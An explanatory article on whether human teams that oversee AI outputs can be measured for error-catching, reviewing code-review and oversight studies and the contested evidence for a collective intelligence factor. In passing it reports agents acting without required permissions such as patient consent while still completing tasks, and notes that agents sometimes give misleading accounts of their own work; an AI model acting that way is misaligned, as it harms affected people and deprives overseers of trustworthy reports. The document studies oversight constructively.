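# Can the error-catching ability of human oversight teams be measured and improved?

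## What is an AI oversight team, and what does catching errors involve?

An AI oversight team is two or more people who share the job of finding faults in an AI system or its output. Software companies, hospitals and universities all need people to check AI outputs, and the European Union's AI Act will require human oversight of the systems it classes as high-risk. Usually nobody knows how many faults the checkers miss. It is also unclear whether some teams are better at finding faults than others, or whether a manager could identify the better teams in advance.

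Suppose three programmers have to check 200 changes to their company's software proposed by an AI coding agent. A coding agent is a program that plans and writes code with little human direction. Programmers call each proposal a pull request, and it joins the shared code once somebody approves it. Twenty of the changes contain a fault, such as a security hole or a wrong calculation, and the other 180 are sound. The programmers read all of them and report 30 as faulty. This is an audit, which is any planned search for faults in an AI system or a set of its outputs. Someone who knows which 20 are faulty then sorts the results.

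| | Team reports a fault | Team passes the change | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change has a fault | 12 (hits) | 8 (misses) | 20 |
| Change is sound | 18 (false alarms) | 162 (correct passes) | 180 |
| Total | 30 | 170 | 200 |

The team's catch rate, also called its hit rate, is the share of faults that it finds, in this case 12 out of 20, or 60%. A false alarm is a sound item that the team reports as faulty. The team raised false alarms on 18 of the 180 sound changes, or 10%. Even at that rate, more than half of its 30 reports were wrong, because sound changes outnumber faulty ones nine to one.

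A catch rate is hard to interpret without the number of false alarms. Three people who reported all 200 changes would have a perfect catch rate but would not have saved anyone any work. Psychologists therefore also use sensitivity, or d′, which measures how well people distinguish faulty items from sound ones, separately from how readily they report a fault.

In ordinary work, nobody can fill in the whole table. The company can investigate the 30 reports and learn that 12 were right, but it doesn't know that eight of the 170 changes it approved contain errors. Research can have the same gap. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) reports a check of 32 runs in which an AI judge had flagged the AI model GPT-5 for breaking procedure on airline tasks, even though GPT-5 had earned full marks. The judge was right in 30 of them, but a check of flagged runs can't show how many violations the judge missed.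 Measuring that requires planted errors, which are known faults added to the material beforehand.

The table also works only if someone can say what counts as a fault. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) discusses an AI system that picks job candidates for interview. It chooses four of ten men and three of ten women, so the women's selection rate is 75% of the men's. The system's provider may have set a standard by which this is unfair, but whether the overseer has to agree is often a matter of discretion. Two reviewers could disagree about such a case, and neither has missed an error until someone settles the standard.

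### What oversight is for, and who does it

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as deliberate human activity that aims to reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. The definition grew out of a 2025 seminar of computer scientists, psychologists, lawyers and others. One or more people monitor the system and intervene when necessary. Because oversight is deliberate, an organisation has to assign people to the job and train them for it. Oversight works to the extent that it makes harm rarer or milder.

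They describe three ways of achieving this, each more demanding than the last. In a handover, a person takes over when the AI fails or reaches the limit of its competence. Error detection means spotting bad behaviour and deciding whether to override it. In what they call synergy, people overrule the AI when it is wrong and leave it alone when it is right, well enough that person and machine together do better than either alone. A catch rate is an imperfect measure of only one part of error detection, because a team that finds 60% of the faults may still miss the most damaging one.

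The most familiar overseers are people who review single outputs, such as the three programmers or a radiologist who corrects an AI-written report on a patient's scan. They often have little time. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025), four groups of three experts had 20 minutes to check an AI system's grading of 82 student answers. That is under 15 seconds per answer, or about 44 if three people split the answers between them. Participants often tried to check every answer anyway, and found this ineffective and frustrating.

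Quite often, no person reviews AI-written code. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) counted recorded reviews of 33,596 AI-written pull requests on the code-sharing site GitHub. About 61% had none. Of those that were reviewed, 59% were reviewed only by AI tools and 10% only by people. In projects that received both AI-written and human-written pull requests, people took part in reviewing about 30% of the AI-written ones and 31% of the human-written ones, so the data don't suggest that people accept AI-written code with less review. But about a quarter of human comments on AI-written pull requests were instructions to an AI agent, compared with fewer than 2% on human-written ones.

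Auditors examine a whole model or the company behind it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that outside experts verify leading developers' claims about safety and security, with access to non-public material such as model internals, training processes and staff interviews. Demand for such experts is about to rise because Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal teams and hire external auditors by December 31, 2026, to monitor model safety (The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*).

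Other people supervise AI agents while they run. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) describes four kinds of work, based on interviews with 17 developers, 12 of them at the researchers' own company: setting limits before the agent starts, planning with it, watching it act, and reviewing the result. How closely people watch varies widely. In an Anthropic study reported by the news site The Decoder, new users of Anthropic's coding agent approved every action automatically in about 20% of sessions, and users gave the agent more freedom as they gained experience.

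These jobs overlap, but some faults are visible from only one of them. For example, a radiologist can correct a single wrong report, while a safety officer who sees months of reports may notice that the system does worse on one group of patients.

The oversight rule in the EU's AI Act, which the European Commission publishes as *Article 14*, requires that overseers be able to understand a high-risk system's limits, notice anomalies, resist over-reliance on its output, and override or stop it. The article sets no minimum rate for catching errors. It specifies a number of overseers only for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other bodily traits. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match from these systems before anyone acts on it, with exceptions in areas such as policing and border control. The part of the Act that covers these systems takes effect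 on December 2, 2027, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14*.

### Three conditions for a catch

According to Gaube and colleagues, error detection depends on how detectable the errors are, how capable the overseer is and what interventions are available. So a reviewer catches a fault only if it is visible in the evidence at hand and the reviewer can recognise it and acts on it.

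A shortfall in any of them produces the same miss. Of the 20 faults in the programmers' batch, perhaps 18 showed in the material they had. They recognised 15 of those 18 and reported 12 of the 15. The catch rate is the product of the three shares:

18/20 × 15/18 × 12/15 = 12/20 = 60%

The company may not notice the eight misses, and they need different remedies. Two need better evidence, three need more knowledge or attention, and three need a change in what people do with their doubts. Training the programmers to recognise more faults would not help with the first two, because those faults were not visible in the evidence they had.

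Reviewers may have no way to see some faults, such as duplicated code. *More Code, Less Reuse* (2026) reports that AI agents repeated code that already existed in a project nearly twice as much as human programmers did. Someone who reads only the changed lines can't notice the repetition, because the original is in another file. Reviewers in the study were more neutral or positive in tone towards the AI-written changes, and the paper's explanation is that plausible-looking code lowers their guard. Tone is weak evidence for that, because a reviewer can be positive and still ask for the duplicate to be removed.

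Recognizing an error takes knowledge as well as attention. A radiologist may look at the right spot on a scan and mistake a bleed for a shadow. People also miss errors when they rely on shortcuts. Some of the developers Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed treated passing tests as a guarantee that code was correct, but tests can only rule out the faults they cover.

Reviewers must also act on their doubts. In *Plausible Is Not Enough*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) asked 239 software practitioners what they do when doubts remain at the end of a review. If a human wrote the change, 19.4% said they would block approval, compared with 43.9% if an AI wrote it. Respondents reported being stricter with AI, but fewer than half said they would block even an AI-written change. These are also questionnaire answers, and respondents faced no consequences for choosing the cautious option.

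An overseer may notice an error and still not act on it. Faas and colleagues draw on earlier work by Sterz and others, who hold that an effective overseer needs the power to intervene, enough knowledge, control over their own actions (which an exhausted or drunk reviewer lacks), and the motivation to do the job properly. An overseer in a team may also stay silent because they assume someone else will speak up. In a hiring example with two official overseers, Gaube and colleagues noticed a risk that responsibility would spread between the two until neither felt it.

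### When the output looks fine

An AI agent that takes dozens of steps to finish a task can break rules along the way and still get the right result, and the result won't show the violations. *BABA-Bench* (Vasudevan, Mehta and Sweeney, 2026) tested 14 AI models on 47 simulated cases, based on real ones, in which an agent helps a patient get care. In one case, the patient needs a new walker, and the agent has to find out which insurer pays, get a prescription and place the order. The agent achieved everything it had to in 921 of 1,974 runs, but in 254 of those 921 (28%) it broke a rule, most often by acting without a required permission such as the patient's consent. A reviewer who checked only whether the agent had achieved its goals would pass all 254, however careful the reviewer was. The researchers could count the violations because experts had specified each case in advance and software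 checked every action against the rules, but few workplaces have anything similar.

To fix this, the team could read the steps too, but there are a great many of them. Claude Opus 5, one of the models in the test, took about 71 steps per case, so 200 such cases would contain about 14,000. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that agents act faster than people can meaningfully review, and that users who face one approval request after another stop paying attention to what they approve. Keeping track of the agent's plan, tools and earlier actions also strains working memory. Asking the agent for a summary isn't a safe alternative, because agents sometimes give misleading accounts of what they did.

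Volume is already a problem for ordinary code review. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Murphy-Hill, 2026) drew on 24 interviews and 2,590 survey answers at one large software company and found that AI-assisted coding had increased the burden on reviewers. Developers who used AI for reviews had no less difficulty keeping up. That may mean the tools don't help much, or that the most overloaded reviewers are the most likely to use them.

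### Good at what?

Suppose the three programmers find 18 of the 20 faults in their next batch. Their manager might conclude that they are a good team in general and would also do well at planning a project or solving puzzles. The manager might instead conclude that they are good at finding errors and could move on to checking AI-written medical reports, or only that they are good at finding faults in this sort of code. People often confuse these conclusions, but evidence for one may not be evidence for the others.

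Some psychologists believe that a single statistical factor, called the collective intelligence factor or c, explains how well a group does on many different tasks. If this factor exists and extends to finding errors, one general test could help to choose teams for any kind of oversight. If finding errors is a separate skill, a test would have to consist of finding errors. If the skill depends entirely on the kind of error, a company would need new test material for each kind of work. One hint of this last possibility comes from a developer in *The Work Behind Delegation* (2026), a study of how programmers supervise coding agents, who remarked that "agents and humans catch different types of errors". This is one developer's impression and compares people with machines, but the same could well be true of two human teams.

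To choose between these conclusions, we need to know whether teams that do well on one task also do well on another. The usual measure is the correlation, a number between −1 and 1 that expresses how closely two sets of scores move together. A correlation of 0 means there is no straight-line relation between them. If the correlation is 0.5 and scores follow a bell curve, a team in the top half on one task has a two-in-three chance of being in the top half on the other, compared with one in two by luck alone.

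Reliability is how consistent a measure's results are when it is repeated. One way to estimate it is to give the same teams two equivalent batches on different days and correlate their scores. A reliability of 0.64 means that 64% of the variance, or spread, in the scores reflects real differences between teams. The rest is noise from things like which faults happened to be in the batch or how well team members had slept. Noise also limits how well a score can predict anything else. With a reliability of 0.64, its expected correlation with any other measure is at most 0.8, the square root of 0.64.

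A test is valid to the extent that it measures what its users want to measure. A test can be highly reliable without being valid. For example, the programmers' combined shoe size would come out the same every time, but it wouldn't show how well they catch errors. To check validity, researchers correlate scores on the test with scores on a criterion task, a separate task that stands in for the real job. If that correlation is 0.3, a team in the top half on the test has about a 60% chance of being in the top half on the job, compared with 50% for a team chosen at random.

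## What is the evidence for a general factor in group performance?

The main evidence for a general factor comes from Anita Woolley, who studies organisations at Carnegie Mellon University, and her colleagues. They gave groups something like an IQ test, a series of short and varied tasks that the members did together. Groups that did well on one task tended to do well on the others, and the researchers concluded that groups have a general ability of their own. Before 2010, most researchers who studied teams thought that a team's ability depended on the task. On that view, as *g versus c* (Rowe, Hattie and Hester, 2021) describes it, a group that writes good intelligence reports may be no good at drafting a strategy or solving a hard equation.

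The idea of a general factor comes from testing individuals. In 1904 the British psychologist Charles Spearman reported that people who score well on one kind of mental test usually score well on other kinds too. A single statistical factor, called general intelligence or g, summarises this tendency and is the main thing IQ tests measure. Woolley, Chabris and colleagues (2010), in *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups*, looked for a matching factor in groups, the collective intelligence factor c.

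### How researchers extract a general factor

Suppose researchers give five tasks to 40 groups. The tasks are scored in different units, such as ideas produced or puzzles solved, so the researchers first convert the scores to a common scale on which each task has a variance of 1, for a total variance of 5. They then calculate the ten correlations between pairs of tasks. From these, a computer finds the weighted sum of the five scores that captures as much of the total variance as possible. This weighted sum is the first factor (strictly speaking, the first principal component). The second factor captures as much of the remaining variance as possible, and so on.

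The first factor's share of the variance depends on how strongly the tasks correlate. If there are k tasks, and every pair has the same positive correlation r, the share is:

(1 + (k − 1) × r) / k

If the five tasks are unrelated, r is 0 and the share is 1/5, or 20%. If r is 0.28, the share is (1 + 4 × 0.28)/5, or 42%. If all five tasks rank the groups the same way, r is 1 and the share is 100%, so a single score describes how each group compares with the others on every task.

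In tests of individuals, the first factor usually accounts for 30–50% of the variance and later factors for much less. Woolley and colleagues used this as their benchmark in 2010. Rowe and colleagues draw three conditions from that paper: the first factor should account for 30–50% of the variance, it should be at least twice as large as the next, and nothing more familiar, such as the members' average intelligence, should explain it.

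The 30% mark is easy to reach. Five tasks get there with an average correlation of only about 0.13. With three tasks, the first factor always accounts for at least a third of the variance, even if the tasks are unrelated. Unrelated tasks also correlate a little by chance in a small sample, which makes the first factor larger. Researchers therefore use a check called parallel analysis, in which they run the same calculation on random numbers and keep only the factors that are larger than the random ones.

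Finding even a large first factor doesn't establish what causes it. A group might do well on every task because its members cooperate well, or because they are intelligent, fluent in English or motivated on the day of testing. Any of these would make scores on different tasks correlate, and so produce a general factor.

### The choice of tasks

If the five tasks were all word puzzles, a strong first factor would show only that some groups are good at word puzzles. Woolley and colleagues therefore drew their tasks from every part of psychologist Joseph McGrath's 1984 scheme, which sorts tasks into four main types by what group members have to do together rather than by subject matter.

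| Type | What the group has to do | Example from the 2010 studies |
|---|---|---|
| Generate | Produce many different ideas | Brainstorming |
| Choose | Agree on the correct or best answer | Visual puzzles; moral judgements |
| Negotiate | Reconcile members' conflicting interests | Planning a shopping trip with one shared car |
| Execute | Coordinate physical actions quickly and accurately | Typing a long text into a shared document |

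A set of tasks can cover all four types without including much error-finding, because checking somebody else's work isn't one of the types. Woolley's *Assessing collective intelligence in human groups* does include checking in its account of how members can combine their efforts. They can work separately and put the results together, pass work down a line, or depend on one another throughout. One example of passing work down a line is a difficult maths problem that one member solves and others then check. Similarly, three programmers who split 200 code changes between them are working separately, but they are passing work down a line if each one reads what the last one approved.

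### The 2010 studies

In the first study, Woolley and colleagues randomly assigned 120 people to 40 groups of three, who worked together for up to five hours. Each person first took an intelligence test alone. The groups then did five tasks: brainstorming, visual puzzles called matrices (picking the shape that completes a pattern), moral judgements, the shopping trip and the typing. At the end, each group played checkers against a computer. Checkers was the criterion task, so Woolley and colleagues did not use it to calculate c.

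These are the correlations between the groups' scores:

| | Brainstorming | Matrices | Moral judgement | Shopping trip | Typing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matrices | 0.30 | | | | |
| Moral judgement | 0.12 | 0.27 | | | |
| Shopping trip | 0.21 | 0.38 | 0.18 | | |
| Typing | 0.13 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.43 | |
| Checkers (criterion) | 0.17 | 0.38 | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.44 |

All ten correlations between the five tasks were positive, with an average of 0.28. The first factor accounted for 43% of the variance and the second for 18%. In the parallel analysis, a factor had to account for about 28% to exceed chance, so only the first factor qualified.

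Scores on the matrices, the shopping trip and the typing correlate with one another at 0.38 to 0.50. The other seven correlations average only 0.21, and brainstorming scores are almost uncorrelated with scores on moral judgement or typing. If scores follow a bell curve, a group in the top half at typing has about a 67% chance of being in the top half on the matrices, but only a 54% chance at brainstorming.

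The strongest link is between the matrices and typing tasks, which look quite different. Matrices require abstract reasoning, while the typing task mostly requires people to divide up a text and avoid typing over one another. The link could arise because some groups are better at working together or because some were trying harder.

Forty groups are too few to estimate the correlation between any single pair of tasks precisely. The true correlation between brainstorming and typing could plausibly be anywhere from −0.19 to 0.42, and the one between matrices and typing anywhere from 0.22 to 0.70. Brainstorming may be a separate skill, or its low correlation may be due to chance. Measurement noise also pulls correlations towards zero. If two tasks each had a reliability of 0.5, and groups' real abilities on them correlated at 0.5, we would expect the scores to correlate at only 0.25. So the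 tasks may have more in common than the table shows.

The general factor, c, accounts for much more of the variance in some tasks than in others. Rowe and colleagues report each task's loading, which is its correlation with c. The loadings are 0.73 for matrices, 0.69 for typing, 0.57 for the shopping trip, 0.36 for moral judgement and 0.32 for brainstorming. Squaring a loading gives the share of the task's variance that c accounts for, which is 53% for matrices and 10% for brainstorming.

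The squared loadings average 31% rather than 43% because they count only the variance that tasks share, while the 43% figure also includes variance that belongs to one task alone. On the stricter basis, Woolley and colleagues report 31% for their first study and 35% for their second. Rowe and colleagues get 22% for the second study, which they list as having ten tasks. The general factor in individual intelligence, g, can look just as weak. It averaged 30% when 85 people took a short intelligence test in a study by Rowe. The benchmark of 30–50% is based on the more generous calculation, so it should be compared with the 43% figure.

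#### Predicting a new task

Groups' c scores correlated at 0.52 with their results at checkers. This is better evidence for a general ability than the 43%, because checkers wasn't one of the tasks that defined the factor. With 40 groups, the plausible range for the correlation is still wide, from about 0.25 to 0.71.

The correlations in the table's bottom row make the result a little less impressive. Typing alone correlated with checkers at 0.44, so the other four tasks added little. The factor analysis weights added nothing, since a plain sum of the five standardised scores would have correlated with checkers at 0.54, calculated from the table. A manager who wanted to predict a group's performance could therefore use an ordinary average of several tasks, whether or not c is a real ability.

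Members' average intelligence predicted checkers performance less well than c did. It correlated at 0.18 with checkers performance and 0.19 with c, and neither correlation was statistically significant. Woolley and colleagues took this as a sign that c is a property of the group and more than the sum of its members' intelligence. But the sample was so small that the true correlation between average intelligence and checkers performance could plausibly be 0.4.

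Groups also played checkers at the end of the same session as the other tasks. If three people got on badly or were bored that day, this would have affected their checkers as well as their typing. The study therefore tested only whether c carries over to a new task on the same day.

#### The second study

The second study was larger, with 152 groups of two to five people. The first factor accounted for 44% of the variance and the second for 20%, almost the same as in the first study. Some groups did five extra tasks, and the researchers found that the results on all ten tasks were still consistent with a single general factor. Rowe and colleagues counted positive correlations in 42 of the 45 pairs of tasks.

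The criterion this time was an architectural design task meant to resemble a complex research and development problem. Groups had 10 minutes to plan and 20 minutes to build a house, garage and pool from limited materials under strict building rules. The researchers also gave the task to 63 people working alone, and the more intelligent ones did better (a correlation of 0.33). Among groups, the correlation with members' average intelligence was 0.18 and not significant, while c remained a significant predictor after controlling for intelligence.

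The link between c and the design task was weaker than the link with checkers. Rowe and colleagues reported a simple correlation of 0.28, which means that c accounted for about 8% of the variance in the design scores, compared with 27% for checkers. Both figures are far below 43%, which is the share of the variance that c explains in the test's own tasks, although people sometimes take it to be the share of a group's performance that c explains.

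### A task closer to finding errors

In *Reading the Mind in the Eyes or Reading between the Lines?*, the same researchers (Engel, Woolley and colleagues, 2014) later gave a 64-minute series of tasks to 68 groups of four. In 32 groups the members sat around a table, and in the other 36 they could communicate only by text chat and didn't know who their teammates were. The first factor accounted for 49% of the variance in the face-to-face groups and 41% in the online groups. In both cases the second factor was less than half as large. The factor therefore doesn't depend on people being in the same room, which matters because many software reviewers work together mainly through written comments.

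Engel and colleagues also added remembering and sensing tasks, which the 2010 studies had not used. In a sensing task, a group saw a grid of words or pictures and answered questions about it, such as which object appeared most often. Of all the tasks in these tests, sensing tasks are the closest to error detection. Rowe and colleagues list loadings of 0.33, 0.43 and 0.52 for a detection task in three samples, so the general factor accounted for 11% to 27% of the variance in detection scores.

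That is some evidence that groups with a high c are better at spotting things, but most of the variation between groups in detection came from other things, including noise. The tasks are also much simpler than an audit. A group counting objects in a grid knows exactly what it is looking for and that there is an answer, while a team checking code doesn't know how many faults there are or what they look like, and has to decide whether each suspicious line is worth reporting.

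### Pooling 22 studies

The largest analysis, *Quantifying collective intelligence in human groups* (Riedl, Kim and colleagues, 2021), combined 22 studies covering 5,279 people in 1,356 groups. It found strong support for a general factor. A group's score on this factor also predicted its performance on a range of other tasks that had not been used to calculate the score.

Pooling studies mainly improves precision. A correlation of about 0.3 has a margin of error of roughly 0.3 with 40 groups, but only about 0.05 with 1,356. The real gain is smaller because different studies used different tasks. Still, with this many groups, chance is no longer a serious explanation for the positive correlations found in 2010.

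Pooling data from different studies doesn't remove the testing habits they share. Woolley and Thomas Malone, a management researcher at MIT, worked on both the 2010 and 2021 papers. Other researchers have sometimes pooled the evidence and reached a different result. In *Clarifying the Structure of Collective Intelligence in Teams*, Graf, Gimpel and Barlow found three separate factors in data from 745 teams, including some from Woolley's research.

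Woolley suggests an explanation for such disagreements, based on the 2021 analysis. Whether one factor or several emerge may depend partly on whether the test includes all the types of task, and partly on whether several members can enter answers at once. If only one person can enter answers, the group's score may depend heavily on that person. This limits what a c score could be used for, because in many real reviews only one person presses the button to approve or reject.

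Rowe and colleagues pooled results for nine criterion tasks from 857 groups, nearly all tested by Woolley and her colleagues, which makes it easier to judge how well c predicts performance on other tasks. The average correlation was 0.26, with a plausible range of 0.10 to 0.40. At 0.26, a group in the top half on the test has about a 58% chance of being in the top half on the new task, compared with 67% at the first study's correlation of 0.52.

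The correlations also vary widely around the average. For team projects at a German university, graded by other students, the correlation was 0.25. For a group presentation that counted for about half of students' final marks, it was 0.11, which is too small to distinguish from zero in a sample of 115 groups. The presentation took place well after the test, in some cases a semester later, so it is closer than checkers to the situation of a manager who tests a team now and needs it to do well months later. One sample can't show that c fades with time, but the strong result from checkers is a poor guide to what such a manager should expect.

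### One ability or three?

Psychologists who study individual intelligence now mostly think of it as a hierarchy, with g at the top and narrower abilities such as memory and visual perception underneath. *The Structure of Collective Intelligence* (Kommol, Riedl and Woolley, 2025) proposes a similar hierarchy for groups, with three narrower abilities called collective memory, attention and reasoning.

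These terms describe how a group organises itself, and have little to do with the memory or attention of any one person. In Woolley's account, a group with good collective memory knows who is good at what and gives people suitable roles. A group with good collective attention does things in a sensible order and shares out the work so that nobody is overloaded while others sit idle. A review team with poor collective attention might have three people read the same difficult file while nine other files go unread. Collective reasoning includes keeping everybody motivated and committed.

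Kommol and colleagues found that this hierarchical model explained the data better than other plausible models. The advantage was largest in established groups, whose members had got used to one another. A team that checks AI outputs every week is more like these groups than like three strangers in a laboratory. If the model is right, two teams with the same overall c could have quite different strengths, and a single score might not be what a manager needs.

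However, the 2025 paper probably uses the same groups as the 2021 analysis. Both report 22 studies, 5,279 people and 1,356 groups, and Riedl and Woolley worked on both. Two separate datasets would be very unlikely to match exactly. The 2025 paper can therefore help to decide which model best describes those groups, but it can't confirm that a general factor exists, because any peculiarity in the original tasks or testing would affect both papers in the same way.

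Good model fit is also weak evidence for the general factor at the top of the hierarchy. Three narrower abilities have three correlations between them, and a general factor has three adjustable loadings, so it can reproduce almost any three positive correlations perfectly. When it does, the model fits exactly as well as one with three correlated abilities and nothing above them. Good fit can therefore support the division into memory, attention and reasoning, but the case for a general ability depends on how strongly the three correlate. A more convincing test would take new groups, preferably recruited by other researchers, and check whether the same three abilities appear and whether they predict anything that a single score does not.

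## Does the general factor hold up in independent studies?

Researchers outside Woolley's circle have mostly failed to reproduce the general factor, though in different ways. Rowe and colleagues reviewed 19 samples, covering 1,359 groups, from research published or reported between 2010 and 2019. Woolley and her collaborators collected 12 of the samples and reproduced the factor every time they tried. Other researchers collected the remaining seven, and all of their attempts failed at least in part.

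Some of these researchers found that groups' scores on different tasks didn't correlate, so there was no general ability to measure. Others found that the scores did correlate, but apparently because some groups had more intelligent members. If intelligence explains the correlation, a general test might still work, but a manager choosing an oversight team could get the same information by giving each candidate an ordinary intelligence test, without forming the teams first.

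### Groups that work by text chat

Information systems researchers Jordan Barlow and Alan Dennis reported the clearest failure to find a general factor in *Not As Smart As We Think* (2016), which tested groups that communicated only by computer. As they explain in LSE Business Review's *'Collective intelligence' is not necessarily present in virtual groups* (2017), they put 324 people into 86 groups of three to five, who talked through Gmail's chat software. The groups brainstormed ideas, chose between college applicants, planned a shopping trip and ran an imaginary candy company. The average correlation between tasks was −0.05, and no pair of tasks had a significant positive correlation.

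Chance is unlikely to explain the average correlation of −0.05. With 86 groups, the margin of error is about 0.2 for a single correlation but only about 0.1 for the average of six. If the true average were 0.28, as in the first study by Woolley and colleagues, a result that low would be extremely rare.

Another possibility is that the tasks were poor measures. Rowe and colleagues point out that there is little evidence that the tasks are reliable, and scores that are mostly noise will barely correlate with anything. Barlow and Dennis partly guarded against this by first giving the four tasks to 91 people working alone. Those scores did yield a general factor, which correlated at 0.32 with a well-known intelligence test. So the tasks could detect a general factor in individuals, but none appeared when people worked in groups.

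Barlow and Dennis attributed their result to the use of text chat. They argued that the 2010 studies had measured an ability to work well face to face, which doesn't carry over to groups that can't see each other. But Engel and colleagues, who are on Woolley's side of the debate, found a general factor in 36 groups that also communicated only by text chat, so text chat alone can't explain Barlow and Dennis's result.

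The effort of coordinating by chat may still be part of the explanation. In another experiment, with 129 online groups, Barlow and Dennis gave about half of the groups software that organised their work on each task. A general factor appeared only in the groups with the software, where all the tasks correlated positively. It correlated at 0.34 with members' average intelligence. Perhaps members' abilities made a consistent difference only when members no longer had to organise themselves by chat. The factor was weak, though, because it accounted for 46% of the variance in three tasks, which requires an average correlation between tasks of only about 0.19.

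Data from the original 86 groups also show that meeting the usual benchmark, a first factor that explains 30–50% of the variance, is weak evidence of a general factor. Rowe and colleagues report a first factor that explains 42% of the variance in three of the tasks, almost the same as the 43% in Woolley's first study. But that factor was little more than the brainstorming score.

### Groups of intelligent people

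Bates and Gupta (2017), in *Smart groups of smart people*, found a general factor but concluded that it was simply the members' intelligence. They ran three studies in Britain and India, with 312 people in 26, 40 and 40 groups. All 30 correlations between tasks were positive. Members' average IQ accounted for about 80% of the differences between groups. When they combined the data from two of the studies, the share was "indistinguishable from 100%".

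In Woolley's 2010 studies, average IQ correlated with c at only 0.15 to 0.19, or 2–4% of the variance. Part of the gap between this and Bates and Gupta's result comes from their use of structural equation modelling, which estimates the ability behind several noisy scores and so removes much of the noise that weakens an ordinary correlation. But noise can't account for most of the gap. Even if the c and IQ scores each had a reliability of only 0.5, correcting for this would raise a correlation of 0.19 only to 0.38, or 14% of the variance.

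Reviewers objected that the samples were too small, and Bates and Gupta replied that their design could detect the effects they were testing. Their reply is reasonable for the effect of intelligence. To account for 80% of the variance, IQ has to correlate with group performance at about 0.89. With 40 groups, the plausible range for an ordinary correlation of that size is 0.80 to 0.94. Estimates from a structural model are less certain, so the 100% figure deserves more caution. Small samples are a bigger problem for their conclusion that other factors, such as social skill, make no difference, because they could easily have missed a modest effect.

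The choice of tasks is a more likely reason for the disagreement. Some of Bates and Gupta's tasks closely resembled intelligence tests, and these had some of the strongest correlations in any of the research. Groups' scores on filling in missing letters correlated at 0.80 with their scores on word fluency and at 0.64 with those on matrices. On a puzzle with one right answer, a group may need only one member who can solve it.

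Groups can even do well at such puzzles without communicating. Rowe and colleagues describe an experiment by Kosinski and others in which people took a matrices test alone. A computer then put them into imaginary groups and used each group's most common answer as its response. Individuals averaged an IQ of 122, while groups of 12 reached 145. Planning a shopping trip with one shared car requires much more compromise, and members' intelligence may matter less.

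### Does c predict anything that intelligence doesn't?

If c just measures the intelligence of a group's members, it shouldn't predict the group's performance better than the members' IQ scores do. Researchers have rarely compared the two directly. The review by Rowe and colleagues includes only four samples in which the same groups had a c score, an average IQ and a result on a later task.

| Sample | Groups | Later task | Correlation with c | Correlation with average IQ |
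|---|---|---|---|---|
| Woolley's first 2010 study | 40 | Checkers | 0.52 | 0.18 |
| Woolley's second 2010 study | 152 | Architectural design | 0.28 | 0.18 |
| Business students, tested by Woolley and Aggarwal | 59 | Improvement over four exams | 0.29 | −0.02 |
| Australian students, tested by Rowe | 29 | Ranking equipment for survival on the moon | 0.10 | 0.20 |

In all three of the samples that Woolley helped to collect, c did better than IQ. IQ did better in the only independent sample, but with 29 groups the difference between 0.10 and 0.20 means very little. Rowe and colleagues also suspect that many of the business students scored near the top of the intelligence test, which would make any effect of intelligence hard to see.

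Three earlier meta-analyses put the correlation between members' average IQ and group performance at 0.28, but in the samples that Rowe and colleagues pooled, it was only 0.06, with a plausible range of −0.08 to 0.20. The lower figure comes from just 366 groups, so unusual samples or tasks may have reduced it. Rowe and colleagues also cite a meta-analysis by LePine and others, which covered 138 studies and found a correlation of 0.27 between the quality of a team's working processes and its performance. The average correlation for c is 0.26. These figures come from different studies and tasks, so the three measures may not be equally good, but the figures give a manager no reason to prefer c.

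The average of 0.26 is also less reliable than it looks, because individual results range from −0.15 to 0.58. The highest comes from 98 groups who learned to coordinate in an economic game. Rowe and colleagues had to calculate it from the share of variance that a statistical model explained, so it isn't an ordinary correlation. Without this sample, the average would be about 0.2.

The lowest result comes from the largest sample, 248 teams who played the video game League of Legends. It is also the result that comes closest to measuring error-catching, because the study tracked how much teams changed over six months on a scale of detecting and correcting errors. Teams with a higher c improved slightly less. That may only be because the better teams had less room to improve, but the result doesn't support using c to choose teams that will learn from their mistakes.

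### Weak loadings and idle groups

In *The Structure of Group Task Performance*, Credé and Howardson (2017) reanalysed six published samples totalling 487 groups and concluded that the evidence for c was weak. They objected that c explained little of the variance in many tasks. They also argued that the correlations between tasks may have been inflated, because some groups may hardly have tried and every group's scores depend partly on its members' individual abilities.

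Some of the evidence for low effort comes from a brainstorming task described in the World Economic Forum's *We've just uncovered a surprising fact about teamwork* (2017). Teams had 10 minutes to think of uses for a brick and earned a point for each one, however impractical. At least one team scored zero. Credé found it hard to believe that a team couldn't think of a single use, and suspected that participants were unmotivated.

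In a small sample, even one group that barely tries can greatly raise the correlation between tasks. Suppose 40 groups do two unrelated tasks, and one group makes little effort and scores four standard deviations below the others' average on both. (The standard deviation measures how far scores typically lie from the average.) This group alone raises the correlation from 0 to about 0.29, as high as the average correlation in Woolley's first study.

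Members' abilities could have a similar effect, since capable people raise their group's score on every task. Credé and Howardson showed in simulations that most of the shared variance between groups could disappear once a model accounted for differences between individuals.

In *Measuring Collective Intelligence in Groups*, Woolley, Kim and Malone (2018) replied that Credé and Howardson had misinterpreted the evidence about how strongly c relates to each task. They also argued that the data don't support the idea that effort and ability inflated the correlations. But they agreed that researchers need better measures of c.

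Their first point is reasonable. The general factor in a short intelligence test can account for as little variance as c does, and few people conclude from this that individual intelligence doesn't exist. Correlations between group tasks are often low but rarely negative. Rowe and colleagues counted 171 of them in 12 sets of results, and 163 were positive. Most of the very low and negative ones came from Barlow and Dennis's work.

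A more serious problem is that c seems to measure different things in different studies. Brainstorming's loading on c was 0.32 in Woolley's first study but 1.00 in two other samples, where c was effectively the brainstorming score. A team that scores high on c in one version of the test might therefore score only average in another.

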